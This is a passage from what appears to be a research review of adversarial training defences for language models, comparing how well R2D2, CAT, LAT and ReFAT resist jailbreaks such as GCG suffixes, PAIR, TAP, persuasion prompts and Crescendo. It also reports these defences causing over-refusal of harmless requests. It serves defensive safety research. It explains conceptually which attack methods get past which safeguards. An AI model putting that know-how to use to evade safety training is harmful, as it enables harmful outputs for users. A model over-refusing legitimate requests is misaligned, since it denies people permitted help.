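R2D2 complied with nearly half of the requests without a suffix, but with none when Mazeika and colleagues appended suffixes from other models. Zephyr still complied 82.3% of the time with those suffixes, so they had not made the requests impossible to understand. Even suffixes that GCG had optimized against R2D2 made it less likely to comply than no suffix.

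R2D2 had therefore learned to refuse in response to optimized suffixes. This works well against GCG, but persuasion prompts have no such suffix. Handwritten templates also lowered R2D2's compliance, from 48.0% to 36.2%, so it may have become more likely to refuse when other kinds of unusual text surround a request. That would explain why it resists templates better than Qwen does, even if it learned nothing about personas.

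R2D2's refusal of direct requests is narrow. It refused 99% of the standard requests but only 52% of the contextual ones. Many of the contextual requests are for more specific help, such as a deceptive email tailored to one person. Mazeika and colleagues included them partly because an attacker could not easily find the answers with a search engine.

### The 2025 re-test

*MixAT* tested a downloaded copy of R2D2 in 2025 as a baseline for its own training method. It used the first 40 behaviours in HarmBench's test set, excluding copyright behaviours. The 2024 figures below are recalculated from the standard and contextual results so that they also exclude copyright and are more closely comparable. All figures are percentages.

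| Attack | Zephyr, 2024 | R2D2, 2024 | Zephyr, 2025 | R2D2, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 90.3 | 7.0 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Human templates | 85.2 | 15.5 | 100.0 | 45.0 |
| AutoDAN | 97.0 | 21.3 | 90.0 | 7.5 |
| Persuasion prompts | 40.7 | 28.5 | 87.5 | 65.0 |
| PAIR | 75.0 | 60.7 | 97.5 | 7.5 |
| TAP | 85.7 | 77.0 | 85.0 | 15.0 |

The 2024 and 2025 figures for R2D2 don't match for any attack. They are closest for GCG, which R2D2 resists well in both tests. The order of the other attacks almost reversed. R2D2 was weakest against PAIR and TAP in 2024, but against persuasion prompts and human templates in 2025. It was far from safe in either test, and in 2025 at least one attack succeeded on 77.5% of the behaviours.

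Different ways of counting probably explain much of the disagreement on persuasion and templates. HarmBench averages over all the prompts for a behaviour. *MixAT* apparently counts a behaviour as broken if any of its prompts works, because every success rate on its 40 behaviours is a multiple of 2.5%, or one behaviour in 40. An average over ten persuasion prompts per behaviour would move in steps of 0.25%. If each of ten prompts had an independent 10% chance of success, the average would be 10%, but at least one prompt would succeed on 65% of behaviours. The 2025 test also used ten persuasion techniques, where HarmBench had used five. Zephyr's persuasion rate more than doubled too, and the relative reduction for R2D2 was 26%, close to the 30% from 2024.

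Counting can't explain PAIR and TAP, where R2D2's rates went down. There are several other possible causes, but some of them are unlikely:

- **Sample.** If PAIR succeeded on R2D2 60.7% of the time, 40 behaviours should have given about 24 successes. The re-test found 3, which is too few to be a matter of which behaviours came first, unless those 40 were very unusual.
- **Final judge.** Both tests used the judge from HarmBench.
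- **Strength of the attack.** PAIR succeeded on Zephyr more often in 2025 than in 2024, and TAP about equally often. The attacks were not weak in general, though they could still have been weak against R2D2.
- **Compression.** The re-test's default set-up stores model weights with only 4 bits each. On another defended model, one trained without compression, this lowered PAIR's success rate from 75.0% to 65.0%, a much smaller change.
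- **Chat template.** This is the fixed format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. Xhonneux and colleagues note that earlier safety tests had used it, and the re-test used it too. A difference in its exact wording remains possible.

A more plausible cause is the judge, whose scores guide the attacker between attempts. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues replaced the closed models in these attacks with Mixtral 8x7B to save money. The re-test kept Mixtral as the attacker but used GPT-4o to score PAIR's attempts. A stricter judge might give every refusal the same lowest score, which would give the attacker little information for improving its next attempt. Against Zephyr, it would mostly keep the attacker from accepting a poor answer as a success. This would fit the PAIR results for both models, but it is only a guess.

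Random variation may also have contributed. *MixAT* reports three runs of PAIR on the same 40 behaviours against the same model, which was trained on perturbed embeddings, and the success rates were 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0%. One run is therefore not enough to measure how well a partly robust model resists PAIR. But variation would have to lower the success rates of both PAIR and TAP by more than 50 points to account for the whole difference on R2D2.

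The re-test's results are evidence that its PAIR and TAP attacks missed prompts that work on R2D2. TAP prompts written for undefended Zephyr succeeded on R2D2 25.0% of the time, compared with 15.0% for TAP prompts written for R2D2. PAIR prompts written for the embedding-trained model succeeded on R2D2 20.0% of the time, compared with 7.5% for those written for R2D2. An attacker can reuse prompts written for other models, so R2D2's true vulnerability is at least as high as the larger figures.

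The researchers also ran PAIR and TAP on 40 harmful prompts from XSTest, a dataset for studying over-refusal. Here the contrast between the two sets of requests is very large:

| Attack success rate (%) | Zephyr, HarmBench | R2D2, HarmBench | Zephyr, XSTest | R2D2, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 85.0 | 7.5 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Persuasion prompts | 87.5 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| TAP | 85.0 | 15.0 | 80.0 | 62.5 |
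| PAIR | 97.5 | 7.5 | 90.0 | 87.5 |

On XSTest prompts, PAIR's success rate was only 3% lower on R2D2 than on Zephyr in relative terms, compared with 92% lower on HarmBench requests. R2D2 refused every direct XSTest request, so it could detect that they were harmful, but it stopped refusing when an attacker model reworded them.

This result matters more than the low PAIR and TAP rates on HarmBench. R2D2's training requests resemble those in HarmBench, and whatever helped it against PAIR in the re-test did not carry over to harmful requests from elsewhere. The result doesn't explain why PAIR and TAP succeeded so often on HarmBench's behaviours in 2024. To settle that, someone would have to rerun the attacks on R2D2, changing the attack's judge, the compression and the chat template one at a time. Until then, it would be unwise to rely on the lower rates as evidence that suffix training protects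 against rewriting attacks.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Xhonneux and colleagues suspected that R2D2 was robust partly because it refused too much. Researchers usually tested models with the chat template on for harmful requests and off for most tests of ordinary ability, a choice real users don't have. If a model learned to refuse mainly when the template was present, researchers would see it refuse harmful requests but miss many of its refusals of harmless ones.

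They wrote 40 simple, harmless requests with the same grammar as HarmBench's, ran them with the template on, and counted the refusals by hand. In the re-test, R2D2 answered only 12 of these 40, and about a third of XSTest's 250 harmless requests that can sound dangerous.

The effect also appears in multiple-choice tests, where there is no obvious reason to refuse. *MixAT* reports scores with and without the template on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Zephyr scores 56.2% without the template and 55.6% with it, while R2D2 falls from 56.1% to 47.8%. Suffix training seems to have had almost no effect on R2D2's score without the template, but R2D2 does noticeably worse with the template, which is how it is normally used.

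Over-refusal might account for most or all of R2D2's lower ASR on human templates, in which case it would need little understanding of personas to get these scores. R2D2 answered about 66% fewer harmless XSTest requests than Zephyr did. If it had become equally reluctant to answer everything, without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, its ASR would also fall by about 66% for every attack. The actual reductions for human templates were 79% over all text behaviours in 2024 and 55% in the re-test. The comparison is loose because XSTest and the template tests use different prompts.

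Persuasion prompts often worked despite this reluctance. R2D2's ASR for persuasion was still 74% of Zephyr's in both tests, while its rate of answering harmless XSTest requests was only 34% of Zephyr's. Suffix training made R2D2 much less likely to answer harmless questions containing an alarming word, but only slightly less likely to answer harmful requests phrased in polite, reasonable language.

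### Training on a wider range of attacks

Mazeika and colleagues interpreted their results more favourably. They noted that R2D2 had a lower ASR than Zephyr for every attack, and concluded that adversarial training can give broad robustness. Because the improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, they also suggested training on several kinds of attack.

The first conclusion is too strong without a control trained on plain refusals, and the XSTest results cast further doubt on the small improvement against PAIR. The suggestion about several attacks fits the evidence better. Wang and colleagues changed the attack used in training, so their experiment gives some idea of how much a different attack would help.

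Three chat models with between 500 million and 4 billion parameters were trained with R2D2's method, using SimpleAdaptive in place of GCG. SimpleAdaptive adds an optimized suffix to a long handwritten jailbreak template, so the training prompts combined unreadable text with a human-style frame. The tests used 70 harmful questions and 12 kinds of attack prompt, including direct requests. HarmBench's judge scored the responses.

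The average attack success rate across the three models and all the attacks fell from 58% to 10%. SimpleAdaptive no longer worked at all. The success rate of AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten templates, fell to nearly zero, as did the rates of four other methods that search for suffixes. The training prompts already contained a template, so the AutoDAN result suggests that a model can learn to resist templates when training includes one. It isn't evidence that suffix training protects against personas.

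PAIR still succeeded 21% of the time and persuasion prompts 19%, both about twice the average over all the attacks. The models were trained on one way of framing a harmful request, and that training helped less against other framings. Both rates are lower than R2D2's on HarmBench, but the models, questions and starting rates differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the template in the training attack.

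The average success rate of Crescendo on the three models was nearly the same after training as before. Crescendo spreads an attack over a conversation, starting with harmless questions and gradually moving toward the harmful goal, using the model's earlier answers to make each next step seem natural. None of its messages needs a suffix or a persona.

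## Do cheaper substitutes for suffix search protect against semantic jailbreaks?

R2D2 needed 128 GPU-hours for one 7-billion-parameter model, largely because it searches over tokens. Three other methods use less compute because they skip that search and alter the numbers inside the model directly. In most tests they protect well against suffixes and fixed human templates. They protect much less reliably against prompts that another model rewrites, and the results vary with the method, the model and the training data.

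### Shifting the embeddings

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), which Xhonneux and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the model against an attack that shifts the embeddings of a harmful request instead of changing its tokens. Embeddings can change gradually, unlike tokens, so the attack can follow the gradient directly.

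Write $E(x)$ for the embeddings of a harmful request $x$, and $\delta_i$ for the shift to the $i$-th one. As before, $t$ is the harmful opening, $r$ is a refusal, and $y$ is a good reply to an ordinary prompt $u$. The attack looks for the shifts that make the harmful opening most likely, with none of them larger than a limit $\epsilon$:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \; \log p_\theta(t \mid E(x) + \delta).$$

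Training then changes the model's weights $\theta$ to do well in spite of those shifts:

$$\min_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p_\theta(t \mid E(x)+\delta^*) - \log p_\theta(r \mid E(x)+\delta^*)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p_\theta(y \mid u)\bigr].$$

This is called a min-max objective because the attack maximizes what the training minimizes. The three terms are R2D2's away, toward and utility losses, with the away loss in the modified form described earlier. The formula leaves out the weights and cut-offs. In each of its ten steps, the attack moves every number slightly in the direction that makes the harmful opening more likely, then shrinks any shift that exceeds the limit. For the 7-billion-parameter models, Xhonneux and colleagues set the limit at 5% to 7.5% of the average size of an embedding.

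The shifted embeddings usually don't correspond to any text. Only about 32,000 points in Llama 2's embedding space correspond to tokens, and the attack can end at points between them. The model can still be trained on these embeddings because it can compute a reply from any embeddings. The aim is to make it refuse throughout the region around a request, in the hope that it will also refuse real prompts that affect it in a similar way.

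Real attacks lie outside that region, however. A suffix adds tokens and PAIR replaces them, while CAT keeps every token close to its original embedding. Only experiments can show whether CAT also protects against these attacks.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, also proved a result about suffixes, using a small linear transformer much like the one in the earlier proof about short suffixes. They found an upper bound on the model's error under a suffix attack, and the bound falls as the limit on the embedding shifts used in training rises. As in the earlier proof, the attack is a stand-in for suffixes, and nothing in it corresponds to rewording a request. The bound also depends on how unevenly the embedding matrix stretches different directions. Fu and Wang found that adding a penalty for this unevenness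 to CAT improved the trade-off between robustness and usefulness in tests on six language models.

In practice, CAT takes much less compute than R2D2, although the difference is smaller than the 299-fold estimate from 2024. *MixAT* reports that training Zephyr 7B with CAT took 6 hours 40 minutes on two A100 GPUs. That is about 13 GPU-hours, a tenth of R2D2's total.

### The first tests of CAT

Xhonneux and colleagues tested CAT on models from 2023 and 2024 with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using 40 HarmBench requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent, before and after training.

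| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70.0 → 5.0 | 12.5 → 5.0 | 27.5 → 15.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 25.0 → 5.0 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40.0 → 40.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65.0 → 0.0 | 90.0 → 77.5 |

On Gemma, Mistral and Phi-3, GCG's success rate fell by at least 80%. PAIR's fell by 45% on Gemma, 14% on Mistral and not at all on Phi-3. Zephyr seemed to be an exception, since PAIR succeeded on 87.5% of requests before training and the paper gives both 0% and 10% as the rate afterward. On Llama 2, PAIR succeeded at most 10% of the time before training, so its success rate had little room to fall.

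CAT did help against mild rewording. Xhonneux and colleagues rewrote HarmBench requests as polite questions, and these succeeded on Mistral 42.5% of the time before training and 15.0% after. PAIR can keep changing the prompt until one works, which may be why it succeeded much more often on the same model.

The choice of loss also seems to matter. A variant called CAPO uses the same kind of embedding attack but needs no ordinary conversations. It trains the model to widen the gap between the refusal and the harmful opening by a fixed amount, compared with the original model. On Phi-3, it cut PAIR's success rate from 40% to 0%, and the model still answered 90% of a set of simple harmless requests. On Mistral, it cut PAIR's success rate to 7.5%, but the model answered only about 64% of the harmless requests.

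Xhonneux and colleagues also ran the CAPO training without any embedding attack, the kind of control that was missing for R2D2. This training changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 percentage points on Gemma and on Phi-3, so the protection against suffixes came from the embedding attack. They did not run PAIR on these controls.

### Shifting the activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes its changes deeper in the model, to the activations that each layer reads and adds its own results to. Researchers generally think these activations represent more abstract properties than embeddings do, so changing them might resemble a change of meaning more than a change of wording.

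Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, shifted the activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit for each layer. The objective has the same structure as CAT's, with activations in place of embeddings. They chose the shifts to make a harmful reply more likely and the refusal less likely, and applied them only at the prompt's positions. As with embeddings, most shifted activations probably correspond to no prompt that anyone could write. Their main method combines these shifts with CAT's embedding shifts, so its results don't measure the effect of LAT alone.

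They compared it with ordinary refusal training on the same kind of data. The results for Llama 3 8B, in percent, were:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with both kinds of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |

In a many-shot attack, the prompt contains many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply.

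Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement against suffixes, but it made the model slightly more vulnerable to PAIR, which rewrites prompts. In this test, adding the shifts lowered the success rates of both GCG's suffix search and PAIR by 77% compared with refusal training alone.

The choice of judge makes this conclusion less certain. The rates in the table come from StrongREJECT, a judge designed to avoid counting failed attacks as successes. PAIR's success rate on the original Llama 3 was 8.9% with StrongREJECT but 54.0% with HarmBench's judge. The choice also affects how evenly the protection appears to spread across attacks. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 2 with embedding shifts alone, success rates fell by 89% for GCG and 83% for PAIR with StrongREJECT, but by 81% and 55% with HarmBench's judge.

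The researchers didn't test human-written templates or persuasion prompts. They did try to break the Llama 3 model by hand and found it fairly difficult, but they succeeded by presenting a harmful request as a history question for school.

### Removing the signal for refusal

Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) has no search at all. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, start from the finding that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. They estimate this direction at each layer by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones:

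$$\mathbf{r} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmful}}(\mathbf{h}) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmless}}(\mathbf{h}).$$

With $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ for the same direction scaled to length 1, removing the signal from an activation $\mathbf{h}$ means subtracting the part that points along it:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}.$$

ReFAT removes this signal half of the time, only during training, so the model needs other ways to recognize harmful requests and refuse them. The direction changes as the weights do, so ReFAT estimates it again every four updates, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. This adds about half a forward pass per update, compared with ten forward and ten backward passes for CAT's attack.

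CAT and LAT search for the most damaging shift, while ReFAT uses the refusal direction on the assumption that it is damaging. To check this assumption, Yu and colleagues compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions of the same length. Refusal directions estimated from the last few layers were close to the most damaging of the hundred. This is a weak test, since a gradient search would probably find worse shifts than 99 random guesses.

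The experiment is especially useful for measuring transfer because it includes refusal training on the same data. The success rates below are percentages averaged over three judges.

| Model and attack | Original model | Refusal training | CAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GCG | 63.5 | 57.5 | 19.9 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B, human templates | 72.9 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 6.5 |
| Mistral 7B, PAIR | 69.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 | 21.8 |
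| Gemma 7B, GCG | 61.4 | 54.7 | 14.9 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 7B, human templates | 26.2 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| Gemma 7B, PAIR | 38.4 | 29.5 | 14.8 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, GCG | 27.1 | 28.3 | 11.8 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, human templates | 7.1 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, PAIR | 29.9 | 29.1 | 16.1 | 11.5 |

Plain refusal training provided most of the protection against human templates. On Mistral it lowered their success rate from 72.9% to 15.3%, and adding CAT's embedding shifts lowered it only slightly more, to 10.1%. On Gemma and Llama 3 the shifts barely changed the templates' success rate. A CAT-trained model can therefore resist old templates well without having learned to do so from the shifts.

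Against GCG, refusal training, the control, hardly helped, while CAT lowered the attack success rate by 58% to 73% compared with that control. Against PAIR, CAT did no better than the control on Mistral but lowered the rate by 45% on Llama 3 and 50% on Gemma.

Of the three methods, only ReFAT clearly helped against PAIR on every model in this test. It reduced PAIR's success rate by 50% to 70% compared with refusal training, which is close to its effect on GCG. But Yu and colleagues tried several settings for ReFAT and kept the published defaults for CAT, which may have given ReFAT an advantage. They also did not test TAP or persuasion prompts.

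ReFAT still failed on some GCG prompts that led Llama 3 to answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues think this is because the harmless requests used to compute the refusal direction were all in ordinary English, and they recommend using more varied requests.

### The 2025 re-tests

*MixAT* compared CAT and LAT on newer models and a wider range of attacks, including persuasion prompts and TAP. It used the same 40 HarmBench requests as its R2D2 test. For Llama 3, the table includes both the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues released and a new one trained with their code.

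| Percent | Llama 3 8B | with CAT | with LAT (released) | with LAT (new) | Qwen2.5 14B | with CAT | with LAT (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 47.5 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 17.5 | 70.0 | 5.0 | 27.5 |
| AutoDAN | 22.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Human templates | 82.5 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 52.5 | 100.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Persuasion prompts | 45.0 | 30.0 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 57.5 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
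| PAIR | 67.5 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 37.5 | 82.5 | 72.5 | 42.5 |
| TAP | 47.5 | 47.5 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 75.0 | 62.5 | 30.0 |
| At least one attack | 90.0 | 82.5 | 40.0 | 67.5 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 75.0 |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 98.0 | 48.4 | 63.6 | 84.4 | 99.2 | 52.4 | 78.8 |

CAT stopped nearly all the suffixes and templates on both models, but had almost no effect on rewriting attacks. On Llama 3, PAIR succeeded on one more request after training than before, and TAP succeeded on the same number. CAT reduced the success of persuasion prompts by 33% on Llama 3 and 48% on Qwen. Someone who tested these models only with GCG and templates would think they were safe, although at least one attack still worked on more than 80% of the requests.

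The CAT-trained models also seem to share weaknesses. TAP prompts written for a CAT-trained Zephyr succeeded 47.5% of the time on the CAT-trained Llama 3, but only 22.5% of the time on the original Llama 3. For PAIR prompts, the rates were 45.0% and 22.5%. So CAT made Llama 3 more vulnerable to these particular prompts. Perhaps fine-tuning on ordinary conversations undid some of Llama 3's original safety training. This would also help explain why PAIR's own success rate didn't fall, but nobody has tested this explanation.

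LAT does not show the same split. The released Llama 3 model resisted PAIR and TAP slightly better than templates, and the new one did so by a wider margin. On Qwen, LAT stopped almost all templates and roughly halved PAIR's success rate. In every case, fewer rewriting attacks succeeded against LAT than against CAT, though PAIR still succeeded on 20% to 42.5% of requests. The two Llama 3 versions differ so much that trusting any single LAT result would be unwise. *MixAT* reports being unable to reproduce the released model's robustness with the official code.

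CAT's pattern is also weaker on Zephyr. For the released CAT model, the re-test ran most attacks on all 240 non-copyright requests in the test set, a much larger sample than 40. PAIR's success rate fell from 90.4% to 20.8%, TAP's from 87.5% to 38.3%, and that of persuasion prompts from 76.7% to 38.3%, while AutoDAN's fell from 87.5% to 0.8%. The protection carried over to harmful requests from XSTest. PAIR succeeded on none of the 40 tested, although it had broken R2D2 on most of them.

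The re-test's 4-bit compression may account for some of Zephyr's resistance. In a run without compression in either training or testing, persuasion prompts and TAP each succeeded 52.5% of the time, PAIR 75.0%, and human templates only 2.5%. These results are much closer to those on Llama 3 and Qwen, but they come from one training run, and results for partly robust models vary a lot between runs.

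CAT may work somewhat better on larger models. On Qwen2.5 32B, it lowered the success rate of TAP from 87.5% to 40.0% and that of PAIR from 97.5% to 65.0%. The success rate of fixed templates fell from 100% to zero, so CAT still protected less against rewritten prompts than against fixed ones.

The clearest conclusion is that CAT protects much better against fixed templates than against rewriting attacks. This conclusion does not extend to every continuous method. Refusal training alone stopped most templates in Yu and colleagues' experiment, so low success rates for template attacks are weak evidence of transfer.

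A 2026 refinement of CAT leaves the gap unexamined. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give more weight to the training examples on which the model does worst. Instead of the average loss, their method, WARDEN, minimizes an expression built around

$$\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{L/\lambda}\bigr],$$

where $L$ is the loss on one example and a smaller $\lambda$ puts more weight on the hard ones. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, and $\lambda$ is 1, the harder one gets 88% of the weight.

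On Llama 3 8B, one version of WARDEN lowered the average success rate of four kinds of attack from CAT's 6.25% to zero. The four were direct requests, human templates, AutoDAN and GCG, all of which CAT already resists. The experiment didn't include PAIR, TAP or persuasion prompts, so it can't show whether putting extra weight on hard examples helps where CAT is weak.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

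CAT makes models much more reluctant to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. In *MixAT*'s tests, models answered at least 98% of XSTest's harmless requests before CAT training and between 42.0% and 52.4% after it. The CAT-trained models did better on 40 simple harmless requests with grammar similar to HarmBench's. Zephyr and both Qwen models answered more than 90% of these, but Llama 3 answered only 65.0%. The WARDEN version of Llama 3 that no attack broke also answered 65.0%.

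This reluctance could account for some of the apparent protection on Zephyr. The CAT-trained version answered 49% fewer harmless XSTest requests than the original. The success rates of persuasion prompts and TAP fell by 50% and 56%, about what would happen if the model had only become half as willing to answer. PAIR's success rate fell by 77%, which is harder to explain by reluctance alone. On Llama 3, CAT cut answers to the harmless requests by half but didn't reduce PAIR's success rate, so an attacker model can evidently find wordings that don't trigger the extra caution.

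On Llama 3 and Qwen, LAT refused fewer harmless requests than CAT and resisted rewriting attacks better. On Zephyr, no setting in the re-test balanced the two well. A version trained to stay close to the original model's replies answered 93.2% of the harmless XSTest requests, but PAIR and TAP each broke it 85.0% of the time. PAIR broke another version, trained on ordinary conversations, 27.5% of the time and TAP broke it 30.0% of the time, but it answered only 38.4% of the harmless requests and scored 22.9% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, where guessing would give about 25%.

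Better training data might prevent many of these refusals of harmless requests. Yu and colleagues trained on data that included 150 XSTest examples, which paired harmless requests that sound risky with helpful answers. Their CAT-trained Llama 3 answered 96.6% of 100 other XSTest requests, about twice the rate in *MixAT*, and PAIR's success rate still fell from 29.9% to 16.1%. The test requests came from the same collection as the training examples, so the model might still refuse other kinds of harmless requests. The same data helped less on Mistral, where CAT lowered the share of XSTest requests answered from 92.4% to 83.6%, while ReFAT and plain refusal training both lowered it to 88.4%.

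## Does training on human red-team prompts resist automated suffix search?

Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave so that its developer can find and fix weaknesses, and the prompts people write for it often become training data. Meta described this process in detail for Llama 2 Chat. That model resists human-written templates almost completely, but the suffix search GCG still breaks it on about a third of requests. It is hard to tell how much the red-team prompts help against suffixes, because HarmBench didn't include a version of the model trained without those prompts. Three other experiments come closer to a controlled test, but one failed to teach the model to refuse, and the other two don't include suffix search in their main results.

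### How Meta trained Llama 2 Chat on red-team prompts

*Llama 2* (Meta, 2023) explains that annotators wrote adversarial prompts by combining a risk category (a topic such as criminal activity, hateful content or unqualified medical advice) with an attack vector (a way of asking). The listed vectors include appeals to authority, false premises, misspellings, metaphors, role-play and languages other than English. These overlap heavily with human templates and persuasion prompts, but none resembles a string found by automated search. Zou and colleagues published GCG in July 2023, the same month as *Llama 2*, so GCG suffixes were almost certainly not in the training data.

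The prompts entered training in several ways:

- **Supervised fine-tuning.** Annotators wrote a prompt that might get an unsafe answer, then wrote the safe answer that the model should give. Meta stopped after a few thousand of these examples because the model was already writing more detailed safe answers than the average annotator.
- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback.** Annotators wrote a prompt, compared several of the model's answers and chose the safest. Meta used these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers for safety, and then trained the chat model to produce answers with high scores. It reused the adversarial prompts in this stage.
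- **Context distillation.** Meta put an instruction to be safe and responsible in front of an adversarial prompt and collected the model's answer. It then trained the model to give that answer without the instruction, but only where the reward model preferred it to the original.

More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, also attacked successive versions of the model. After each exercise, Meta used the results for further training. On the 7B model, prompts that got a violating answer fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. On average, a new version refused about 90% of the prompts that had worked on the previous one.

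The hourly figure is a better test than replaying old prompts, since people could change their approach after a refusal. One red-teamer found that asking for a song, story or poem reliably got early versions to write what they otherwise refused. But the hourly figure measures resistance only to people, who can try a limited number of prompts in an hour and have no gradient to guide them.

### Llama 2 Chat on HarmBench

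Mazeika and colleagues tested all three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. The success rates over the 400 text behaviours, in percent, were:

| Attack | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Human templates | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Persuasion prompts | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| PAIR | 9.3 | 15.0 | 14.5 |
| TAP | 9.3 | 14.2 | 13.3 |
| GCG | 32.5 | 30.0 | 37.5 |

On all three model sizes, GCG succeeded at least twice as often as PAIR and at least 17 times as often as human templates. Meta trained the three models in much the same way, so their results are not independent evidence of the pattern.

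The overall rates also understate GCG's strength because they include 100 copyright behaviours, on which the 7B model hardly ever produced the protected text under any attack. Without those, GCG's success rate on the 7B model is 42.3%, compared with 1.0% for human templates. On contextual behaviours, GCG raised the 7B model's compliance rate from 3.0% for direct requests to 58.0%, but it lowered R2D2's.

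R2D2 resists GCG much better than it resists PAIR, and Llama 2 7B Chat shows nearly the opposite pattern. Both models refused at least 99% of direct requests for standard behaviours, but GCG broke Llama 2 on 34.5% of those behaviours and R2D2 on none. Ordinary refusal can't explain that difference, so R2D2's training on suffixes must have added something that Llama 2's training did not.

Llama 2 Chat does have some protection against suffixes, though. Vicuna 7B v1.5 is a useful comparison because its makers started from the same pretrained model but fine-tuned it on conversations with commercial chatbots instead of running a red-teaming programme.

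| Attack | Vicuna 7B (%) | Llama 2 7B Chat (%) | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 66.0 | 0.5 | 99% |
| Human templates | 39.0 | 0.8 | 98% |
| Direct request | 24.3 | 0.8 | 97% |
| Persuasion prompts | 18.9 | 2.7 | 86% |
| PAIR | 53.5 | 9.3 | 83% |
| TAP | 51.0 | 9.3 | 82% |
| AutoPrompt | 56.3 | 15.3 | 73% |
| GCG | 65.5 | 32.5 | 50% |

The difference is largest for attacks built on handwritten text and smallest for GCG. AutoDAN uses the same loss as GCG but almost always fails against Llama 2 Chat, which suggests that the model is vulnerable to the unusual strings GCG can find, not to optimization in general.

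### Stronger and weaker suffix searches

Testing Llama 2 Chat with only the older search methods would have made it look safe from suffixes. Three of these methods rarely succeeded on the 7B model: PEZ 1.8% of the time, GBDA 1.4% and UAT 4.5%. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) had warned before GCG existed that weak attacks can make a model look safe. In its experiments, the best text attacks of the time failed to find a working input even when the researchers had guaranteed that one existed.

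GCG can miss working suffixes too. *AmpleGCG* (2024) tracks the suffixes that GCG tried for one harmful request on Llama 2 7B Chat. Some low-loss suffixes failed, while many with a higher loss succeeded. This can happen because the loss scores each word of the target opening as if the model had already written the words before it.

In an example with invented probabilities, an opening has 20 tokens. One suffix gives the first token a probability of 0.2 and makes the other 19 almost certain, for a total loss of about $-\log 0.2 = 1.61$. Another gives the first token 0.6 and each of the others 0.9, for a loss of $-\log 0.6 - 19 \log 0.9 \approx 2.51$. GCG would keep the first suffix because its loss is lower, but with that suffix the model will probably begin with an apology instead and then refuse.

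*AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) uses a model trained to generate suffixes, so an attacker can try many per request. In a test of 100 requests on Llama 2 7B Chat, at least one suffix worked for 90% of the requests with 100 suffixes each, and for 100% with 200. Two judges had to agree that an attack had succeeded. These rates aren't comparable with HarmBench's 32.5%, because HarmBench doesn't give the attacker a hundred tries. If the suffixes were independent, each would need only a 2.3% chance of success for at least one in 100 to work on 90% of requests. But for an attacker who can keep trying, the rate at which at least one suffix works is the more relevant measure.

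Search methods are still improving. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, run several short searches and continue only the promising ones, instead of running one long search. They report higher success rates in less time for several GCG-based attacks.

Longer suffixes can also help the attacker. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) uses a deliberately simple task in which a model must never output the word "purple". GCG became harder to run as models received more training against the word. For one version of Llama 2 Chat, the successful search used a 200-token suffix and 1,500 steps, compared with 20 tokens and 500 steps in the original GCG experiments. A model that withstands a standard search may still fail under a longer one, so HarmBench's GCG results are best read as a lower bound on what a determined attacker with access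 to the weights could achieve.

### Why the Llama 2 results are only an observation

The table can't show that human red-team prompts caused Llama 2 Chat's resistance. Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat differ in almost every aspect of their training after pretraining, including the ordinary conversation data, the training methods and the amount of safety data. Llama 2 Chat's lower GCG success rate might come from the red-team prompts, the reward model or more training to refuse harmful requests.

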